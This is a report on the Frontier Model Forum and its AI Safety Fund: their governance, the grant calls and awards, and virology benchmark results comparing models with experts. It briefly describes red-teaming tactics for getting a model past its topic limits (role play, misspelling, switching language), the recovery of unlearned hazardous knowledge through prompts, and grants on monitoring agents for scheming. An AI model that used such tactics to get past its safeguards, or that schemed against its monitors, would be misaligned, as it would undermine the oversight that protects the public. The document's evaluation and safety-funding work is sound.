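# Safety research funded by frontier AI developers: the Frontier Model Forum, its AI Safety Fund and self-governance

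## The frontier developers, their Forum and the AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that six large AI companies fund and oversee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It works on the safety and security of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Companies that build such models are called frontier developers. In October 2023 the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, a programme of just over $10 million in grants to outside researchers, mainly for research on testing these models for dangerous abilities. The Fund has since made two rounds of grants. Opinions of it differ, largely because the companies that help pay for the tests also make the models being tested.

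### Four ways of testing a model

A frontier model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text, images and computer code. Inspecting the finished program doesn't show anyone, even the company, everything it can do, so people find out by trying it.

An *evaluation* is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. To measure an ability, a tester might give a model a set of railway timetables and ask for a journey with two changes, having written down beforehand what a correct answer looks like. The tester could then measure a tendency by asking for a journey that no train makes and checking whether the model admits this or invents a train. Evaluation is the broad term, and the other three terms fall within it or overlap with it.

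In *red-teaming*, people or other programs play the adversary. The Forum's companies agreed in 2023 to define it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. For example, the maker of a cooking assistant may want it to talk only about food. The red team tries to get it to discuss football by using role play, misspelling words or switching to Portuguese halfway through, and logs every attempt that works so that the maker can fix the problem. Red-teaming is good at finding failures that nobody thought to list, but poor at showing that none are left.

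A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One might consist of two hundred crossword clues, each with one accepted answer, scored by the percentage right. Keeping the clues the same lets a tester compare two companies' models, or this year's model with last year's. But it also means the answers can end up in the material a company uses to train its next model, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on them.

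An *uplift study* measures how much an AI model helps people do a task, rather than testing the model alone. For example, a study might recruit sixty volunteers who have never mended a bicycle puncture and give thirty of them, chosen at random, an AI model and the other thirty an ordinary search engine. If 24 of the first group and 18 of the second mend a puncture within an hour, the success rates are 80% and 60%, and the uplift is 20 percentage points. Researchers recruit volunteers, despite the trouble and expense, because a model can do well on written questions about bicycles and still be little help to someone mending a puncture. Safety studies replace the puncture with a more dangerous task, usually a laboratory procedure or a computer intrusion, or with a safe substitute for one.

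Developers could do all of this themselves, and they do much of it, but there are good reasons for outsiders to design some of the tests. A test of whether a model can help with hazardous work on viruses needs virologists to write it, and an AI company may employ few of them. People who built a model also tend to try it in the ways they expect others to use it. A test that one company writes for its own model is of little use for judging a rival's, and one of the Fund's stated aims is to enable "standardized, third-party evaluations". Governments and the public are also more likely to trust a clean result when the company did not write the test. Later sections consider how far this holds when the company helps to pay the person who did.

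### The Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum together on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The week before, President Biden had met seven AI companies, including these four, to seek voluntary safeguards for their products and to discuss regulation, according to AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum*. The four companies said the Forum would draw on its members' technical expertise to advance evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions for the industry.

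Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and no other company seems to have joined since. The Forum's *Membership* page listed the same six members in mid-2025, and its *Publications* page, a dated list of its output that runs to 31 July 2026, includes no announcement of a seventh.

Three mandates now define the work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*:

1. to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security;
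2. to advance the science of the subject;
3. to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information about it.

Across its mandates, the Forum is concerned with severe harm to the public, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyber attacks. Under the first mandate, it had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports by the end of July 2026, on matters such as biosafety thresholds and third-party assessment. The Fund falls under the second mandate. Under the third, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about flaws in their models, such as ways round the safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or tamper with the models; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

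The Forum has changed its mission statement over time. In October 2023 the statement included a fourth aim, since removed, of supporting the use of AI on society's biggest challenges. In September 2024 the Forum's mission page still gave the second aim as advancing "independent research and science of frontier AI safety". The current version omits "independent research" and adds "security". The omission may mean little, since the Forum still describes the Fund as a supporter of independent research.

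The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a category in the US tax code that exempts business leagues, chambers of commerce and similar associations from income tax. Charities fall under 501(c)(3). Organisations like the Forum exist to further the common interests of a line of business, and many of them lobby. The Forum says it does not, but it does communicate with government. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it sent US agencies five public comments on their plans and drafts, and in June 2026 its Executive Director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on AI and cybersecurity (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

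To join, a company must first show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. When the Forum launched in 2023, its founders used "frontier" for models that would exceed the abilities of existing ones (Campus Technology, *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development*, 2023). The current membership test is looser and counts any model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or assessments of high-risk abilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company some months behind the leader can therefore qualify. The Forum says it chose this threshold deliberately, to include more companies with something to contribute.

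The conditions on safety are more demanding, at least on paper. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must give evidence of a review process that covers the whole life of a model and "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society, though the published criteria set no amount for this support. It must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

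Members' fees fund the Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. A little over half of the Forum's spending in those years went on programmes, and most of the rest went on administration. The Fund's initial commitment was several times the Forum's yearly revenue.

Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has led the Forum since October 2023. An operating board of members' representatives oversees him. The annual report for 2024-2025 names six people, one from each company:

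| Company | Board member | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
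| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs, judging by their titles, and all six come from member companies.

In July 2023 the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up an Advisory Board "over the coming months", with members from diverse backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. The companies repeated the promise that October in nearly the same words. Eleven months later the Forum was still saying that a "global advisory board" of leaders from academia, civil society and elsewhere would inform its work. Its current description of its governance mentions only the Executive Director and the operating board. Its annual report names no advisers, and its list of publications includes no announcement of any appointments. Some private arrangement may exist, but there is no public record that the Advisory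 Board was ever formed, and the Forum seems to have given no explanation.

### The launch of the Fund

The companies announced the Fund on 25 October 2023, the same day as Meserole's appointment. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, they argued that industry had advanced AI's abilities quickly over the previous year and that academic safety research now had to catch up. The money would go to independent researchers anywhere in the world, at universities, research institutions and start-ups. The "primary focus" would be new evaluations and red-teaming techniques for potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier systems.

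Eight backers stood behind it. Four were the founding companies: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four were philanthropic:

- the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation;
- the David and Lucile Packard Foundation;
- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, in whose place the Forum now lists his philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences;
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk.

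According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), its copy of the joint announcement, the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed the money. More important for judging the companies' influence, the announcement gave only a total, "over $10 million", without dividing it among the eight funders, so it does not show whether the developers contributed most of the sum or a modest part. The Forum has since described the Fund as a $12 million initiative. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum after the launch, are not listed among the Fund's supporters.

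The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, was to administer the programme with the help of an advisory committee of outside experts, company experts and people with grant-making experience. The committee was to serve only the Fund and was separate from the Forum's missing Advisory Board.

Earlier in 2023, the Forum's members had signed up to voluntary AI commitments at the White House, including one to help third parties discover and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The Forum called the Fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment" because it would give outsiders the means to evaluate and understand frontier models. But the Fund matches the commitment rather loosely. The Forum later used "vulnerability" to mean a weakness that someone can exploit, such as a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, whereas the Fund focused mainly on dangerous capabilities, which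 a model may have even when every safeguard works. Red-teaming can look for both. Because the commitments were voluntary, the companies themselves decided what would count as keeping them.

### Timeline

- **July 2023.** Seven AI companies meet President Biden about voluntary safeguards. On the 26th, four of them found the Forum.
- **25 October 2023.** The Forum names Meserole as Executive Director and announces the Fund.
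- **8 February 2024.** The Forum joins the consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, as a founding member.
- **1 April 2024.** The Fund opens its first round of grants.
- **20 May 2024.** Amazon and Meta join the Forum.
- **28 March 2025.** The Forum announces its members' agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities.
- **June 2025.** The Meridian Institute announces that it will close, and the Forum begins to manage the Fund directly, as the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page records.
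- **11 December 2025.** The Forum announces the recipients of the second round.
- **4 June 2026.** Meserole testifies to the House subcommittee.
- **15 September 2026.** OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a separate standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- **December 2026 or early 2027.** The three companies hope to launch that body, tentatively the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report in The Information that Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed without independent confirmation.

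## How the Fund was run and how its grants were chosen

When the companies launched the Fund in October 2023, they promised a call for proposals "in the coming months", with grants to follow soon after. The Fund instead made its first grants to researchers it had invited. It did not open a competition to all eligible applicants until 18 November 2024, nearly 13 months after the launch.

### A first round by invitation

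The Meridian Institute, the non-profit that administered the Fund, announced the invited round in April 2024. Meridian said in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that the money would go to "solicited grantees" working on new methods of evaluation, red-teaming and benchmarking. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, according to the Forum's annual report.

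Inviting applicants is quicker than running a competition, and in a small field the administrator may already know most of the groups that can do the work. But it gives outsiders no way to judge the choice. The Fund doesn't seem to have published how many groups it approached, how it chose these twelve, or whether the companies suggested any names.

Meridian promised to name the recipients on the Fund's website that July and to publish their research results there. It also invited researchers to register their interest in later, open rounds. The broad priorities for those rounds were identifying safety-critical risks in frontier models, assessing ways to deal with them, and implementing safeguards.

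From the start, the Fund restricted its grants to research on deployed models, meaning those already released to users.

### The three open calls

The second round had three requests for proposals (RFPs), all under Meridian Prime, the name Meridian used for its work on the Fund.

| Call | Opened | Proposals due | Budget cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $600,000 |
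| Cybersecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $600,000 |
| AI agents and synthetic media | 16 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | $500,000 |

The Fund planned to support 8 to 10 projects across biosecurity and cybersecurity, at $350,000 to $600,000 each, and said it might support more if the proposals were good enough. It set no target for the December call.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP: Biosecurity AI Research* (2024) suggested six topics, four of which were evaluations. Researchers might test whether a language model could help someone hide the making of a biological weapon, for instance by dealing with contract laboratories for them. They might also test how much a model adds to biodesign tools (specialised programs for biological design), how well it serves as a research assistant to someone with harmful aims, and whether it contains information on how to get round the controls on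 dangerous viruses.

The other two topics were unlearning, which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model after training, and safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The Fund noted that existing unlearning methods were weak because users could often recover the knowledge with clever prompts or a little further training. For open-weight models, it wanted safeguards that users could not easily remove.

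In the AI Safety Fund's *RFP: Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024), Meridian suggested testing whether models can find and exploit new security flaws, automate complex attacks or adapt existing attack code. It also wanted psychologists and behavioural scientists to help test models on phishing and other attacks that rely on deceiving people, and it asked for better methods of forecasting AI's effect on cyber operations. Its strictest requirements were for uplift studies. Researchers had to recruit people with relevant backgrounds and a realistic spread of skills, and compare AI assistance with alternatives such as ordinary software tools, internet access or coaching from an expert. The choice of comparison matters because a novice with an AI model may do much better than a novice with no help, but no better than one with a search engine or a teacher.

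The December call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP: AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), moved further from the Fund's original focus on dangerous capabilities. An AI agent is a system that takes actions on its own, often over many steps. Much of the call concerned identity and record-keeping: how to prove which agent is acting, whether anyone has tampered with it, and who authorised a change. The Fund also wanted ways to detect unexpected behaviour and to help people oversee systems that act faster or more often than a person can check. The last topic was synthetic media, meaning AI-generated images, sound, video and text. Researchers could test whether watermarks and other marks of origin withstand attempts to remove or forge them.

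All these topics were examples, and the Fund welcomed other proposals within each field. It also recommended reading on biosecurity and agents, including work by Anthropic and OpenAI and papers from universities and independent organisations. The inclusion of the two companies' work is weak evidence of their influence, since they had done some of the best-known work on these subjects. The biosecurity list even included a piece by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, whose title recommends risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools.

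### Who could apply, and on what terms

Academic laboratories, non-profits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities" could all apply. The Fund's calls did not define the last category, but ordinary companies were eligible in practice, since Nemesys Insights LLC received a grant.

Projects could last at most one year, which suits a benchmark or a single experiment better than research that must follow several generations of models. The limit also leaves little time to spare for a study that must first recruit volunteers and obtain ethical approval. The AI Safety Fund kept the deployed-models rule in its cybersecurity and agent calls but loosened it for biosecurity, where it allowed work on frontier models, their applications or related tools such as biodesign software.

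Applicants for the two November calls had nine weeks to apply but could send in questions only in the first week. Some may well have missed that chance, since the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC 2024) circulated the calls to its researchers on 4 December, nine days after the deadline for questions. Its researchers then had under seven weeks to write a proposal, including any time the university needed for internal checks. The agent call ran for about six and a half weeks, over Christmas and the New Year.

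Applicants submitted proposals through a portal on the Fund's website. They had to read a template of the grant agreement beforehand and confirm that they could sign it. They also had to say whether the Fund could share their proposal with other philanthropists, so a strong proposal that the Fund rejected might have found money elsewhere, though there is no public record of whether any did.

### The eight criteria

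The Fund used the same eight criteria in all three calls, with small changes to fit each subject.

| Criterion | What a proposal had to offer |
|---|---|
| Impact | Results that could improve safety in practice |
| Feasibility | A timeline with clear milestones, and plans for likely problems |
| Relevance | Direct application to frontier models, and a grasp of existing research |
| Peer review | A plan for getting feedback from other researchers and for having them validate the findings |
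| Technical qualifications | A record in AI safety and in the subject of the call |
| Ethics | Safety protocols, secure handling of data and a procedure for sensitive discoveries |
| Equity | A contribution to equity and diversity in the research community |
| Accessibility | Open-source release, or a justification for limiting access |

Qualifications were one of the criteria, but the Fund said it was open to people without a track record if their project was promising and "particularly well-scoped", and suggested that they name experienced advisers. It gave no weights for the criteria, so applicants could not tell whether a weakness on equity, for example, would count against them as much as a weakness on feasibility.

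The ethics and accessibility criteria could conflict. A good test of whether a model can help with dangerous biology may itself contain dangerous biology, and publishing all of it would give some help to the people the test is meant to guard against. The Fund left it to applicants to propose a balance and to its evaluators to judge it. None of the eight criteria covered applicants' ties to the companies, which the Fund addressed through a separate conflict-of-interest policy.

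### Safeguards against the funders' influence

The most visible safeguard was the administrator, the Meridian Institute. Five partners founded it in Colorado in 1997 to work on conflicts over land, air and water, according to its *About Meridian*, and it later added climate, food, health and technology. Its staff were mainly facilitators, strategists, project coordinators and finance people. Meridian could run a grant programme without building or selling AI itself, but it probably needed outside help to judge proposals on virology or computer intrusion.

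Some of that help was to come from the companies. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), published the day after the launch, the Meridian Institute described the Forum as its partner and said it would draw on the "technical and operational expertise of its member companies". The Fund's advisory committee was also to include experts from AI companies. A press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation noted at the time that the Forum hadn't said who they would be, and no list of members seems to have appeared since. Company experts can improve a review because they know how the models work and which tests already exist. But they may also have to judge research that could embarrass their employer, and without names or rules on stepping aside, outsiders can't tell how the committee handled this.

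It isn't clear that the committee chose the grants. In the April 2024 announcement, Meridian asked it only to advise on further ways of sharing the research. In the open calls, the Fund attributed the scoring to "our grant evaluators" but did not name them. The running headers of the two November calls mistakenly carry the title of a different document, a May 2024 draft of the Fund's "terms of reference" for technical review. So Meridian seems to have drafted formal terms for its reviewers, but they don't appear to be public.

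Applicants also had to be eligible under the Fund's conflict-of-interest policy. Going by the Fund's wording, the policy covered applicants, but it is unclear whether it also covered the people who judged applications. Their coverage matters more for the question of the companies' influence. The Fund put the policy and the template agreement on its old website, but no public copy of either seems to survive.

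The loss of the agreement matters because such contracts normally settle what a researcher may publish. An agreement could give a funder no say, thirty days to comment on a draft, or the right to hold a paper back. The public record does not show which of these terms the Fund's grantees accepted, or whether the companies could see results before anyone else.

In the material it published, the Fund favoured open-source release and required grantees to plan for other scientists to check their findings. It also expected them to control sensitive discoveries, and at least one set of results waited for a review before publication. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's post *Latest from the FMF* reported that Nemesys Insights had used a grant to build a collection of about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. The data and papers were "forthcoming, pending an information hazard review", which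 is a check for material that could help someone cause harm. The check is reasonable for such a collection, but the Forum did not name the reviewer or explain what would happen if the researchers disagreed with the result.

The remaining safeguard was a statement in all three calls that the Fund was "independent of its funders" and that critical views of them "will not preclude" an award. This was useful because a researcher who had publicly attacked OpenAI or Google might otherwise have assumed that applying was pointless. But the promise was narrow. A reviewer could still count an applicant's criticism against a proposal without automatically rejecting it. The promise also applied only to views applicants already held, and did not protect a grantee whose results later turned out badly for a funder.

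### The change of administrator

Meridian announced on 12 May 2025 that it was closing (Meridian Institute, 2025), though the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a shrinking supply of work and the funding conditions for American non-profits. It said it would lay off most of its staff, finish or transfer its projects and complete the closure by the end of September. Nothing in its account relates to AI or the Fund.

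The closure came after the Fund had received the last proposals, on 31 January, but before it had announced any awards. The Fund told applicants in a notice on its home page that the Forum would take it over and announce the outcome of the recent round. The notice seems to survive only in an unofficial copy. The Fund explained the choice of the Forum by citing its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new priorities in AI safety.

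That reasoning fit poorly with the rest of the page, which still described the Fund as "independently administered by Meridian". The Forum's main qualification was its closeness to the companies, even though distance from them had been one of Meridian's selling points. The Forum did know the programme and the field, and it could keep the grant round going while Meridian shut down. But the Fund did not say whether it had considered a university, a foundation or another non-profit instead. There is no sign that the companies sought the change, but it gave them more control, because the Forum answers to a board made up entirely of its members' employees. The Fund's four company backers all had seats on that board, and all had built models that a grantee might test.

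By 13 June the Frontier Model Forum was directing questions about the Fund to its own address. Meridian had ceased operations by July, and the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Privacy Policy* gives 31 August as the date of its full closure. The second-round awards came in November, after Meridian had closed and about ten months after the proposals, so the Forum must have made the final awards. It is less clear who ranked the proposals. Meridian had more than three months between the last deadline and its closure notice, so its evaluators may have done most of the work by then, but the Forum may equally have started afresh. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* credits the choice to "a rigorous review process" without saying who carried it out.

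The Forum has publicly described fewer safeguards since the transfer than the Fund did under Meridian. The table compares what the Fund published under Meridian with what the Forum has published in its announcement, annual report and page for the Fund.

| Safeguard | Under Meridian | Under the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | A separate non-profit | The developers' own association |
| Advisory committee | Announced, with no members named | No mention |
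| Conflict-of-interest policy | A condition for applicants | No mention |
| Grant agreement | Template open to applicants | No published text |
| Review criteria | Eight, without weights | No new criteria |
| Criticism of funders | Not a bar to an award | No repetition of the promise |
| Names of recipients | Promised for July 2024 | Published, with project titles |

The Forum may still have a safeguard where the right-hand column shows a gap. It may well have honoured the old terms for people who applied under them in January 2025, and it may also have private rules. But it has not published any such rules, so an outsider now has less information than an applicant had in November 2024.

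The Frontier Model Forum also changed its page for the Fund. In an earlier version, the Forum said that Meridian Prime administered the Fund "independently", and it sent readers to the Fund's own website for more information. The Forum no longer describes the administration as independent or refers readers to that website, though it still describes the research as independent. That can be true, because a researcher may work freely on money that comes through an industry body.

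The Forum does seem to regard outside review as useful. In the same June post, it described a large laboratory study that it was funding jointly with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review all the results before publication and decide whether and when to release them. The Forum made this grant itself, outside the Fund, and the board was meant to prevent harm from sensitive findings. Still, the Forum said publicly in advance who would control publication, and no one has published the same information about the Fund's grants.

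### What the Fund awarded

The Fund's two rounds came to about $9.2 million in 23 grants.

| | First round | Second round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | By invitation | Open calls | |
| Grants | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Total | $4 million | $5.2 million | $9.2 million |
| Average grant | $333,000 | $473,000 | $400,000 |

The totals come from the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, which gives the second total as "more than" $5.2 million, and the averages are calculated from these totals. The average grant rose by about 42% between the rounds but was still below $500,000, the lower of the two caps.

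The Frontier Model Forum selected the second round's 11 projects from over 100 proposals, a success rate below 11%. The first round's rate is unknown because the Fund never said how many groups it had invited.

The Forum did not say which call each grant came from, but some of the titles indicate it. At least three projects, on monitoring agents for scheming, on overseeing networks of agents and on sanctions among agents, clearly fit the December call. That leaves at most eight for biosecurity and cybersecurity, the bottom of the range the Fund had planned for those subjects. The Forum lists synthetic content among the subjects of the round, but none of the titles mentions watermarks or synthetic media. The Fund may have received no strong proposals on the subject, or a grant with a broader title may cover it.

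Two of the 11 recipients, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had finished earlier projects with the Fund's money by June 2025, months before the second-round awards. They may have been chosen again because their earlier work was good, or because having been invited to apply before gave them an advantage in the open round. There is no way to tell without the scores. Because these two received more than one grant, the 23 grants went to at most 21 organisations.

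The awards are harder to reconcile with the Forum's statements about the Fund's size, because the Forum has given two figures. It still calls the Fund a "$10 million+" initiative on the Fund's page, but gives $12 million in its annual report. Both can be correct, but the Forum has not explained whether somebody gave more money after the launch, the original sum earned interest or the first figure was merely cautious. Before any administrative costs, the two rounds left about $0.8 million if the Fund had $10 million, or about $2.8 million if it had $12 million. At the average size of a second-round grant, the smaller sum would pay for one or two more projects and the larger for nearly six.

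In his letter in the annual report, the Forum's Executive Director, Chris Meserole, gave a third figure, writing that the Forum had "allocated more than $10m" for research through its partnership with the Fund. The two grant rounds total about $0.8 million less than that. Meserole may have included administrative costs, money set aside for future projects or the Forum's own grants, such as its share of the laboratory study with Sentinel Bio. He may also have been describing the size of the Fund rather than its awards. The Forum hasn't published accounts for the Fund that would show which explanation is right.

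### What the Fund has not disclosed

Most of what the public record lacks concerns the companies and the judges:

- how much each company and each philanthropist gave;
- who sat on the advisory committee and who reviewed the proposals;
- what each recipient received;
- what Meridian charged for its work, and what the Forum has charged since;
- how the Fund scored and ranked the proposals.

The Fund was essentially a corporate programme with some charitable help if the four companies gave nine-tenths of the money, but if they gave only a third, the philanthropists had at least as good a claim to set its rules. Knowing the exact sum for each grant matters less, because the caps and averages give a fair idea of scale. Funders often keep reviewers' names private so that reviewers can be frank about colleagues, but the Fund could still have published how many reviewers worked for AI companies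 and when they had to step aside.

No public record suggests that the Fund has made a grant or opened a call in 2026. When the Forum announced the second round, it said the remaining money would go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent obstacles to progress in AI safety and security, but gave no sum, date or procedure. The Forum's list of updates includes an item from February 2026 on information sharing, but nothing about the Fund after the announcement of 11 December 2025. In August 2026, the Forum's page for the Fund still listed two rounds and the same plan for the remaining money, but no longer had the form for researchers to register interest in future rounds.

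## What the grants paid for

Twelve groups shared the $4 million of the Fund's first round, but the Forum names only two in its annual report and posts about grants. SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and Nemesys Insights, an American research company, each built a benchmark on biological risk.

For the other ten, the Frontier Model Forum's annual report gives only the round's themes: biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive AI behaviour. If their grants were average in size, the ten received about $3.3 million between them. Acknowledgements in research papers would normally help to trace such work, but ones that mention the Fund are hard to find. Even *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Nemesys's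 benchmark, names no funder and mentions the Forum only as the source of a definition. Some of the ten may therefore have published useful work that outsiders can't connect with the Fund.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Virologists learn much of their trade from colleagues rather than textbooks. When an experiment fails or an image looks odd, they ask someone who has used the method for years what to try next. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether an AI model could give that kind of advice. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each of the 322 questions describes a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Of these questions, 221 include an image and the rest are text only.

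The questions cover virology methods with "dual-use potential", meaning that the methods could help either a vaccine programme or someone with harmful aims. They also cover some closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous to include.

SecureBio recruited virologists to write the questions. Each had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six. Many joined after meeting the team at the American Society for Virology's annual conference, because the project was hard to explain in an email to a stranger. The 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience.

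Each question then had to pass two checks. Other experts reviewed and edited it, with neither side knowing who the other was. People without expertise also tried to answer it with a web search, and SecureBio dropped any question they could answer. Fewer than two-thirds of the questions passed both checks. The Center for AI Safety published the test with SecureBio. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), the Center's commentary in AI Frontiers, gives the number of virologists as 57 instead of 68. The lower figure may leave out people whose questions failed the checks, but neither account explains the difference.

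The recommended format is harder than ordinary multiple choice. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the person or model must select every correct one and no incorrect one. There is no partial credit. The AI company Reflection, which builds open-weight models, sets out the rule in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The term in brackets is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. Reflection's tests also counted refusals as wrong answers, so a cautious model's score could understate its knowledge.

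Under this rule, a virologist can judge most statements correctly and still score low. One who is right about 80% of statements, with mistakes independent of one another, would get all seven statements in a question right only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would do much worse, getting a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question right once in 1,024.

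For the human baseline, SecureBio gave expert virologists questions from the areas they said they knew best. The experts had neither written nor reviewed these questions, and they could use the internet, as the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) notes. They averaged 22.1%. SecureBio then compared each expert with the models on the same questions to produce the percentiles in the right-hand column.

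| | Score on the test | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94th |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75th |
| Expert virologists, on their own subjects | 22.1% | |

AI Frontiers reports that older models also outscored most of the experts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o beating 53% of them and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beating 67%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median expert, and Google had released it in February 2024, two months before the Fund opened its first round. When the results came out in April 2025, models had been ahead of most of the experts for over a year, but no one had measured it this way.

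SecureBio released a second version in July 2026 with 279 questions. Of these, 172 have images (49 fewer than before) and 107 are text-only (six more than before). Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on the text-only questions, three times each and without tools. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, came first with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%. Reflection's own model, Beam, tied for third with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52%. Experts had scored 21.1% on the same questions.

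Subtracting o3's 43.8% from GLM-5.2's 56.4% would not measure a year's progress, because the questions have changed and the newer scores leave out images. Leaving out images may not affect the results much, since *Reasoning4Sciences* cites a study of 27 models in which text-only questions already showed the main trends. Comparing each model with the experts is safer. The best model in 2025 scored about twice the experts' average, and the best of these open-weight models scored about 2.7 times that average.

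### What a high score shows about laboratory work

The answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right solution to each problem. Individual virologists matched this consensus less often than SecureBio had expected, and the leading models matched it more often. SecureBio attributes this to the models having learned from advice by hundreds of specialists, scattered across papers, patents and online forums. On a few questions, the models' answers consistently differed from the key. The key may be wrong in such cases, but once models outscore the people who wrote it, it is hard to tell whether the error is in the key or in the models' answers.

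SecureBio also says that the test doesn't measure danger directly. Laboratories use all the techniques in it every day for beneficial research. The worry is that a model able to solve problems with ordinary methods could do the same with harmful ones. One objection is that only a trained person could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can take a beginner far enough to get stuck on the kinds of problems the test covers.

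The Center for AI Safety went much further, arguing in its commentary for AI Frontiers that public models with these skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". It reasoned that until recently only a few hundred people from the top virology programmes had such skills, and few of them wanted to cause a pandemic. Hundreds of millions of people can now use an AI model, so even a tiny proportion with bad intentions would be many people.

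That argument works only if a model gives its users most of what a trained virologist has. A written test can't establish this, because it leaves out manual skill, equipment and months of repeated attempts. Almost all of the virologists SecureBio asked, who had helped write the questions, thought that a model as good as they were would speed up their research considerably. But none of them was using one at work, so this is weak evidence.

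Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, is more sceptical of such tests. Its *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that published benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that models soon score so highly that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Even benchmarks of practical skills omit many complications of real work. Epoch AI adds that the tests arguably miss physical bottlenecks in making a weapon, and that answering the strongest sceptics probably requires studies of people doing physical tasks.

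The virology test still has room for higher scores, since GLM-5.2 got over 40% of the text questions wrong, but beating the experts on it no longer distinguishes leading models from each other. The same is true of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar set of 100 questions from July 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a score of 31% beats the median expert on that test, and all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%.

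Reflection also ran a small trial with people, which shows that a model can score well on a test and still give novices little practical help. It recruited 20 novices with no scientific education and gave half of them Beam and the other half Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Both models had scored over 50% on the virology test. The participants had five hours to write a plan for a difficult task involving a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria that Reflection had commissioned from Nemesys Insights. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3.

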